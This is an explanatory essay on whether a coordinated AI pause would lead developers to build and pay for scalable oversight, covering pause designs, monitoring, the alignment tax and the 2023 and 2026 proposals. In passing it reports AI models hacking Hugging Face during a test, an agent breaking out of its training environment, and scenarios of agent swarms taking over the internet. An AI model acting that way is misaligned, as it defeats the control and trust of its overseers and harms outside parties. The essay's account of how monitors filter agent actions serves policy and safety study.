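# Would a coordinated AI pause be used to develop and adopt costly oversight?

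## Pauses, oversight and what oversight costs

A coordinated AI pause is an agreement among developers, or a rule imposed on them by governments, to stop building AI systems more capable than a stated level for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Its usual purpose is to let research on making AI models less likely to cause harm (safety research) catch up with research on making them more capable (capability research). Support for slowing down now reaches inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to back an international effort to build tools for controlling the speed of AI development, but they did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

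The extra time from a pause would make AI safer only if researchers used it to develop better ways of supervising AI and developers then adopted those methods, even though they require more money and computing power and reduce speed. Rivals could agree to a pause without either of these happening.

### Kinds of pause, and what each one stops

A fixed-term pause ends on a set date. The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the proposal as an early sign of expert alarm. The chief merit of a fixed-term pause is that everyone can see whether the date has passed. But developers who expect the pause to lapse can spend it preparing for a burst of building afterwards, as Finke (2026) points out in *International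 Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The unused potential that builds up during a pause is called overhang.

An open-ended pause has no end date and no test for when to end it. Some supporters hold that nobody should ever build AI beyond a certain level. A pause treaty with no exit clause can be hard to leave, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties such a treaty generally binds its members until all of them consent to end it, with a few exceptions such as a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke objects that the pause could then outlast the danger.

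A conditional pause ends when someone passes a test, called the resumption condition. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a repeating version in November 2026. As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would adopt common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Under this proposal, a company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, also prefers restraint that applies anew at each level of capability. He thinks people mislead themselves by imagining one big pause after which "the race resumes unaltered".

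Writing the test is the hard part. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. He recommends combining the types, starting with a fixed period. After that period, a new organisation founded at its start would set the conditions for going further.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, which is how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the word. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wants companies to keep training models but take adequate time to make each one safe, and to have outside evaluators confirm that it is safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use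 the word more loosely to cover any control over when developers build AIs above a specified capability level, and the first of their four options is a temporary pause.

The choice of what a measure stops is separate from the choice of when it ends. A measure can stop the training of better models, the use of models inside a company to do AI research, or the release of models to the public. The simplest option that Lifland and colleagues offer is to make companies spend all their compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on) on serving customers, which would stop training but keep existing models on sale. Taken literally, this rule would also leave no compute for safety experiments, even though the purpose of the pause is safety research. They regard it as a stopgap. Their second option would reserve, for example, at least 70 percent of compute for customers and at least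 25 percent for safety work that the company must publish, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else.

Their third option does not limit training but restricts internal use. A company could use a model for AI research only some months after its training ended, perhaps nine, so the newest model could not help build its successor. The fourth sets a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would judge, and lets a company advance whenever it can show it stays below that level.

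Governments have already tried limits on release. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. A limit on release alone keeps a model from the public but leaves its developer free to train the next one. At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a long halt to both large training runs and research on algorithms, arguing that if either continued, capabilities would keep improving. By that reasoning, a cap on training compute alone, though often called a pause, is a form of pacing, because research on algorithms could still improve capabilities.

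### Supervising work that people cannot check unaided

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. Suppose an AI agent works overnight and submits a 30,000-line change to the software that selects a company's training data. An engineer who reads 300 lines an hour needs 100 hours to read it, and by then the agent has submitted a dozen more changes. The engineer can run automated tests, but these catch only the failures somebody thought to test for.

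Anthropic already has a milder version of this problem. By May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Human review became a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of them in time. That is useful, but the exercise measured ordinary mistakes, so it gives little evidence of how the reviewer would fare against a model that was trying to hide something, especially a model of the same family with the same blind spots.

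Researchers have several families of method for the 30,000-line problem:

- With AI-assisted critique, a second model reads the change and points the engineer to the lines that look wrong.
- In debate, two models argue for and against accepting the change, and a person judges the arguments instead of reading all the code.
- In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the stronger one will learn what the supervisor meant and outdo it.
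- Interpretability checks examine the computations inside the model for signs that it was pursuing something other than the task.
- Monitoring tracks what the agent does, blocks dangerous actions and passes suspicious ones to people.

Debate has the most developed theory. It starts from the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the example of a logical formula. A person may be unable to work out whether any combination of values makes it true, but if an AI supplies one that does, the person can check it by plugging it in. Debate is meant to extend this to questions with no such short proof. Two debaters take turns, and a judge decides whether the transcript establishes the answer. The paper also raises the difficulty that an AI's advantage may lie less in computation than in facts about the world that it has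 learned and people have not. A judge cannot check those facts by plugging them into a formula.

The practical evidence is thinner. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures and remedies for AI agents, describes the support for debate as mainly theoretical and considers it premature to rank oversight methods for working agents. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment with four oversight games, one of which involved finding a backdoor in code. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system it supervised. Every method did worse as the system grew stronger, so a method that is good enough for this year's models may not be for next year's.

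Monitoring is the kind of oversight that developers already run at scale, but humans do only a small part of it. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's measures of agent oversight, and the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported the numbers in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Out of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, the real-time system blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags around 100,000 a week. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a human reviewer, so the oversight depends on the automated filters picking the right 50.

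### The alignment tax

An aligned AI system does what people intend. The alignment tax is the extra money, compute, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system safer. Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all its performance.

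The tax includes a fixed cost, paid once to invent a method and get it working, and a running cost, paid every time someone uses it. A hypothetical developer spends $10 billion a year on compute to run its models. Researchers spend $300 million developing a new monitoring method. The method needs a second model to read along with the first, which adds 8 percent to the compute bill, or $800 million a year. After three years the running cost has reached $2.4 billion, eight times the fixed cost, and it grows with every new customer.

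If a pause leads governments to pay the whole $300 million and publish the method, the developer still faces $800 million a year in overhead once the pause ends. If researchers use the pause to cut the overhead from 8 percent to 4, the developer saves $400 million a year. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* records alignment researcher Paul Christiano's general distinction between getting the tax paid, through persuasion or coordination, and trying to reduce it. A pause might do either, but not if it only produces new methods without making them cheap or binding anyone to use them.

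Real budgets include both kinds of cost. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates how an AI company might publicly report its compute use. In the example, models that monitor for misuse take 4 percent of all compute, which is a running cost. Research that does not advance capabilities takes another 4 percent, and capability research takes 64 percent. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). IT之家 reported that the company cautioned that this share is a poor measure of total effort, because safety research often needs far less compute than training a frontier model.

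Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, divides the tax differently in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, into lost performance, development cost and delay before release. He measures lost performance in compute, so if a safer model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, its tax is 100 percent. For development cost, he uses InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. He guessed that this training cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most customers preferred the result, so for them the performance tax was negative. Safety methods that also improve the product can spread without a pause. Adoption is more doubtful for methods like the second model reading along, which customers pay for but never notice.

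Some costs recur with each generation of models. Leike expects current techniques to fail on more capable systems, which would require new alignment work each time. If AI systems can do that work for 1 percent of a new model's development cost, and keeping those systems aligned adds 1,000 percent to the cost of the work, the total is still only 11 percent of the development cost. A company might accept that more readily than an added cost on every customer query.

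### Why developers wait for one another

A developer that takes on the tax alone has to charge more, ship later or sell a weaker product. Leike thinks that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive where several companies sell similar models, since customers can easily switch. Pausing alone has the same problem. Anthropic wrote that one company could pause immediately but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause, because it would mostly change which company leads. Carlsmith says that a company with a lead can use it to work on safety, but only until its rivals catch up. A company that pauses without a lead drops out of the race, and the remaining companies continue to pose the risk.

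Acting together is supposed to remove the penalty for caution. Carlsmith illustrates this with two countries racing towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Each believes that humanity faces a 50 percent chance of extinction if it gets there first, 60 percent if the other does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, rushing too looks sensible because it lowers the risk from 60 to 50 percent. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent, and a country may well decide that winning is not worth it. Both racing and restraint can therefore be stable, and the countries have to reach restraint together. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument fails for a government or company that does not believe in the danger, because it will rush whatever the others do.

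His example is about the decision to hold back. Whether to pay for oversight after a pause is a different decision, which an agreement to stop training does not settle. Its costs are smaller and more certain, and companies will face it while competing for customers again.

### From time to safer AI

For a pause to end in better-supervised AI, five things have to happen in order:

1. Time. Developers have to stop or slow down and be able to verify that the others have done so. This link breaks if someone trains in secret, or if overhang lets everyone make up the lost months at once.
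2. Resources. Some of the compute and staff that the pause frees has to go to safety research. Companies could instead put the chips to work for customers and the staff on new products.
3. Methods. The research has to yield oversight that works on models stronger than the present ones, and that may take longer than the pause lasts.
4. Adoption. Developers have to use the methods and keep paying for them. A method can work well and still lose to an 8 percent saving.
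5. Resumption. Development has to restart only when the methods are ready for the next models. A deadline can arrive first, or a government can withdraw.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Two governments could observe an agreement for two years while safety researchers received almost no compute. A pause could also produce an excellent monitoring method that companies dropped once a price war began. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Those terms cover the first and last links but leave the middle three to the developers.

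No coordinated pause of frontier AI has yet tested this chain. The US restrictions of summer 2026 applied to individual companies and concerned access to finished models. The evidence on the five links therefore comes from proposals, formal models, moratoria in other fields and the behavior of competing companies.

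## What the 2023 pause letter and the 2026 slowdown proposals wanted the time for

### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute wanted labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and governments were to impose one if the labs could not arrange it quickly. Other work could continue, and Fortune (2023) reported that companies could keep refining the systems they already had.

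The institute wanted labs and independent experts to use the six months to write and adopt shared safety protocols for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols had to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is a very high bar, since there was no agreed way to show that a model was safe even by ordinary engineering standards. The institute's footnote to the phrase supports only a lower bar. It cites the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, under which systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk".

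The institute also wanted research to refocus on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". That list mixes safety goals with qualities companies already sell, such as accuracy. A developer could have spent all six months making GPT-4 more accurate and buying chips for its successor without breaking the letter's terms.

The letter leaves out much of what was needed to turn the pause into work on the protocols. The institute named nobody to bring the labs and experts together, and it set no share of staff or compute for writing the protocols. It called for a verifiable pause but gave nobody the job of verifying it. "At least" six months sets a minimum length but no end date, and the letter does not require the protocols to be finished before work resumes.

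The Future of Life Institute's other papers from the same weeks conflict on when the pause should end. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), written for the public, describes a pause of six months, without the words "at least". *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), written for governments that April, calls for labs to pause until they have protocols that ensure safety beyond a reasonable doubt. If the labs had stopped in March and written no protocols by late September, they could have resumed under the FAQ but not under the policy paper.

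The institute wrote in the FAQ that the regulatory measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months. It mainly hoped that companies would stop racing and coordinate on a safer way forward, while the pause helped to gather political will for those measures. It answered the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant by saying that training compute is a good proxy for a model's power. The pause could therefore apply to training runs above some compute threshold, but the institute did not propose one.

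Only one of the policy paper's seven recommendations is to fund more AI safety research. The institute cited an estimate of about 100 full-time AI safety researchers worldwide, probably a lower bound, and compared it with nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022. It proposed that any new national AI labs give at least 25 percent of their resources to technical safety projects, but it proposed no figure for the companies that would have paused. The paper also suggests ways to check on AI developers, including government monitoring of data centres and chips that alert regulators to unauthorised training runs, but the institute offered these as general regulation and did not tie them to the pause.

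Other researchers soon supplied some of the terms missing from the letter. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and other developers then pause related work. They analyse the danger, put precautions in place and resume only when they reach set safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests the models of several developers. Jonas Schuett, who helped design the scheme, compared it with the letter in an interview for Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* He said that a failed test would trigger each pause, that its length would not be arbitrary, and that there might be many pauses rather than the one the institute had asked for.

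### What happened instead

No company paused. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) pointed to a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, said that no new laws had passed and no major technology company had committed to being open about its training data. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* judged that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to persuade the world to slow AI down. By then the White House had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies, which Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios were "not nearly up to the task".

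After a year the gap between talk and training was wider. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote that the companies had if anything sped up, with vast investments in infrastructure for larger models. He could also list some official action:

- President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the US government.
- At a summit in Britain, 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a promise to cooperate on safe AI.
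- The European Parliament had passed the AI Act.

Companies had also started writing rules for themselves. In September 2023, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which ties the company's safeguards to the capabilities of its models, and OpenAI released a similar framework that December. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute.

It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, partly because many of the accounts that credit it come from its organisers. The EU's law plainly had other origins, since the draft already required assessments of high-risk systems before deployment when the Future of Life Institute wrote its policy paper. Public alarm had other sources too, including ChatGPT, which was released less than four months before the letter. The institute reported one direct link, that UNESCO had used the letter to press its member states on AI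 ethics, but that is a small result. Axios judged, plausibly, that the letter helped to make deep fears about AI normal to express. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter had lost its organisers credibility with AI developers, the people they most needed to persuade. The letter probably changed what people were willing to say in public and may have hastened some official action, but there is no good evidence that it produced any particular law, company policy or institute.

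The public appeal failed to obtain a pause, so no company ever had idle training chips or researchers looking for a new project. The episode therefore did not test what companies would do with a pause.

What happened after the letter is weak evidence about whether labs would use a pause to develop oversight. Labs and outside experts could have written shared protocols without stopping training. Apart from the voluntary White House commitments, companies wrote separate policies instead, so a shortage of time was probably not their only obstacle. The institute argued in its FAQ that the labs themselves would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with each other, and that a commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. On that view, they failed to cooperate in 2023 because they were still racing. That is possible, but it means the letter's plan depended on labs cooperating once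 the race stopped, and the plan included nothing to bring that about.

### The employees' statement and Amodei's first essay

The 2026 proposals came from the companies themselves. In June, Anthropic called for the option to pause, and a few days later OpenAI proposed an international body that could slow development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. The employees' statement followed in July.

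*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says the world might need more time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. It does not specify whether it means oversight of models or of companies. Its only request is for an earlier step, the creation of tools to control the pace, which it says the world does not yet have. The signatories (1,171 in one copy, with slightly different totals elsewhere) include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the statement has support from company leaders as well as other employees. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

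An example of the missing oversight came to light in the following weeks. For months, OpenAI had been training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company found this out only after its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, part of his widely read blog on AI, that the incident left many people far more alarmed.

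It was also one of two reasons Amodei gave for his September 12 essay. He thought a more capable swarm of agents that was no better aligned might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

Amodei wrote that pacing must not be "an empty exercise" and that companies should use the time to work on alignment. He thinks that if a slowdown gave them even an extra year or two for this work before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also wanted time for the public to debate how society should use AI. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much.

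His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some kinds of agreement would need government support to be legal.
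3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

All three steps are about checking and coordinating, and the companies would have to do the alignment work. But the first step fills a gap in the 2023 letter, because an evaluator inside a company could see whether a slowdown had changed what its researchers worked on.

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He wrote that without China, democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead. If that lead is shorter than the year or two he wants for alignment, the first two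 steps cannot provide enough time by themselves.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the other large labs agreed with him within nine hours. Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 letter and now runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but wrote that the details needed work. All three endorsed a slower pace in these replies without describing a use for it. Altman came closest, telling Fortune that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public in 2026. He also promised to admit evaluators and said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. By October he was taking his staff through three pacing proposals under discussion in the industry, but The Information, in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing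 2.0’ Problem*, doubted that the labs would easily agree on any of them.

### The two proposals of November 30

Anthropic and OpenAI both published more specific plans on the same day. In his sequel, Amodei outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. The speed limit is the most concrete element. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that the period could grow over time.

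Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company wanted the time to secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no security incident had forced the decision, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a ninth of the year he had hoped for in September.

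Nolan reported that Anthropic had also already transferred dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period, and was moving more than 100 others. If the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, it may extend the delay. This is a kind of condition for resuming, and more than the 2023 letter had, but Anthropic alone decides whether it has met it.

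Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they gave human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan's two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab must show that it has enough safeguards before passing one. The limits would be measured by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which Pachocki had suggested the week before. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

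Of these proposals, OpenAI's plan comes closest to making better oversight a condition of going further. Under the 2023 letter, a company could have waited out the six months. Under OpenAI's plan, a company that had reached a limit would have to improve its monitoring to get past it, which would give it a commercial reason to do the research. But the incentive works only if the limit is defined and enforced, and Constantin found that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that did not.

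| Proposal | What stops | What the time is for | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Shared safety protocols | Unnamed outside experts, for the protocols; nobody, for the pause | Open after a minimum of six months |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet; it asks for tools to slow automated AI development | Emerging risks, security, oversight | Open | Open |
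| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing; capabilities grow more slowly | Alignment, public debate | Embedded evaluators | No date; the lead over China limits the slowdown |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones; for Anthropic, the start of its next pretraining run | Slower self-improvement; security and alignment | Auditors and embedded evaluators | 60 to 90 days (14 in Anthropic's trial); for pretraining, Anthropic's own judgement after at least six weeks |
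| OpenAI, November 2026 | Building models above an agreed limit | Safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor models | Open | Proof of enough safeguards for the next limit |

### Would a slowdown mainly serve the leading companies?

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, responded to Amodei's September essay by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, their appeal would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend regulation to their own advantage.

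The suspicion is economically plausible. During a slowdown, the leading companies would keep selling the best models while challengers waited for permission to build better ones. Audits and risk assessments would also take a larger share of a small company's revenue than of Anthropic's. Investors do not seem to have been frightened by the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is weak evidence, though, because a stock less than two weeks old could have moved that morning for many reasons.

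The companies can reply that they have since done some of what Sacks demanded. In September an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment at OpenAI. OpenAI says it then stopped training and testing its strongest models, at "a real competitive cost", as Constantin reported. Anthropic has its six weeks, and neither company waited for a law. The design of the proposals also somewhat weakens the suspicion. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it would hold back the leader and give followers time to close the gap. OpenAI's limits would also reach the strongest model first, although a fixed ceiling would stop a newcomer from overtaking too.

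Amodei's position on the law is better evidence, because he opposes two things that a company seeking shelter would normally want: a single national rule that overrides stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits for anyone who complies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care.

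Mowshowitz agrees on both points but still considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", which is closer to the view of the company's critics in the safety movement. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and some of them argue that it has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, Nolan reported.

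A slowdown could both protect the leading companies' profits and make AI safer, so benefiting from one does not prove they are insincere. The suspicion matters more for how they would use the time, because a company that gains from the slowdown itself would be better off even if it never did the promised alignment work. Staff transfers like Anthropic's could show whether companies are doing that work, but the numbers so far come from Amodei.

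## Where the freed compute and staff would go

If a law forbade a frontier AI company from doing capability research, the company would still have to pay for its chips and researchers, so it would look for other work for them.

The obvious use for the chips is serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its registration statement, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and other uses, and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. A company with unmet demand can earn revenue from the chips it moves to paid work.

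In a coordinated pause, however, every company would have spare chips at the same time. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for, is just above one, so a 1 percent price cut raises sales by slightly more than 1 percent. If the elasticity is 1.1, companies that wanted to sell twice as many tokens would have to cut prices by about 47 percent, and their revenue would rise by less than 7 percent. The long-run response could be larger, because customers may find more uses for cheap tokens over time. But once the companies had met the backlog, an extra chip might earn them little, so lending it to safety researchers would cost them less than it does now.

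Researchers would have other options:

- They could make existing models cheaper to run. That saves money immediately, but some of the same techniques would make the next training run cheaper too.
- They could build products around a fixed model, such as better tools and memory for agents. This can make a model much more useful without any training, so a ban on training would not touch it.
- If the pause permitted small experiments, they could improve algorithms and save the results for the restart, which would add to the overhang. This is most attractive when everyone expects the pause to be short.
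- They could leave for a company or country outside the agreement.

Some chips might sit idle. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, because the tools for checking what runs in them are not ready. He describes himself as a non-expert, but Lifland and colleagues also expect that countries with no preparation might have to switch off most of their chips for a time. Switching chips off makes compliance easy to verify, but it also means nobody can use them for safety experiments.

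Safety research competes with these uses and is usually the least profitable. If a company spends $100 million on a monitoring method that prevents a rare disaster, most of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it. If the company publishes the method, its rivals get it free. Companies still fund safety work that improves their products or prevents embarrassing incidents, and some fund more because their leaders believe AI is dangerous. A ban on capability research would free compute and staff for safety research but wouldn't change how profitable it is.

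Staff may be easier to redirect than this suggests. Anthropic's transfers in November indicate that at least some engineers who train and run models can work on security and monitoring. But Anthropic chose to make those transfers, and a pause would not require anyone else to do the same.

### How companies divide their compute now

According to rough estimates that Gan collects, about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's share was about 60 percent in 2025. Anthropic's own accounts show that serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026, went to research and model development, but also to free users and the company's internal use.

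These figures measure dollars and do not separate safety research from capability research. The closest measurement is Anthropic's, which put safety work at about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July. If research took 73 percent of all compute, safety work would have used about 4 percent of the total. Moving a tenth of the capability share to safety work would raise safety's share to about 11 percent. A pause could therefore more than double the compute for safety experiments while leaving most of the freed chips for customers, provided that safety researchers had enough good experiments to run.

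Some outsiders want far more. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

### Rules for directing the resources

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and proposes policy, has tried to design rules for where the compute should go. Its four options from August 2026 would affect safety research very differently.

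The simplest option, a temporary pause, would leave capability research no compute. The second option sets minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety work. To enforce the 25 percent minimum for safety, Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish the code and results of everything they ran on that compute, with limited exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. A company that used the safety compute for capability research would then bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

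Publishing safety research could lead a company to keep its production code out of the experiments to avoid leaking it, so its researchers would study less realistic systems. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough that they could tolerate all of it going to capability research instead, and raise it once the arrangement seemed to work. Even so, when they model the 25 percent floor, they assume it would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute spent directly on capability research, which would double the effect of the 5 percent that their rule leaves for such research.

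The third option, the lag on models used for AI research, does not divide the compute, so a company could still spend its whole research budget on capabilities, using older models to help. Without an exemption, the lag would also keep the newest models from safety researchers. Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse.

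The fourth option, a ceiling on risk, would also let the company decide the split. It would still give the company a commercial reason to pay for oversight, because better monitoring could lower its assessed risk and let it advance sooner. However, the company might pay only for work that would lower its risk in the next assessment and neglect research that would take years.

Lifland and colleagues would introduce the options roughly in order of difficulty and would choose either the floors or the lag. They also want governments and companies to try a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent now, because nobody knows which publication rules would work.

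In November, Dean and Larsen proposed a cap instead. Capability research would get at most 15 percent of a company's compute, and the rest would go to uses such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year's delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it partly to put a more durable agreement in place, so not all of the year would go to developing oversight.

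They illustrate the change with two imaginary disclosures:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer traffic reused for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Both columns are illustrations of where compute might go, not measurements or forecasts, and the second leaves more for capability research than the 15 percent cap would allow. Of the 46 points taken from capability research, 32 go to customers, 7 to monitors and 7 to other research. Safety research gains only part of the last 7, because research that does not advance capabilities also includes some product development. A company could comply with a cap without giving safety researchers anything extra, unless the cap came with a floor for safety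 research.

Taxes have the same limitation. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on research compute, a progressive tax below the cap and a limit on individual training runs. The tax would make research more expensive, but a company could respond by selling more to customers. If the rules covered all research, they would restrict safety work too.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

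In July 2023, OpenAI created a superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and by Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Gan notes that the company pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this oversight research, over four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a share of the compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total later grew fivefold, the promised amount would equal only 4 percent of the new total. OpenAI also did not specify how much the team would get each year.

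The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20 percent. In his reply to Leike, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it, but he gave no figure for the compute the team had received.

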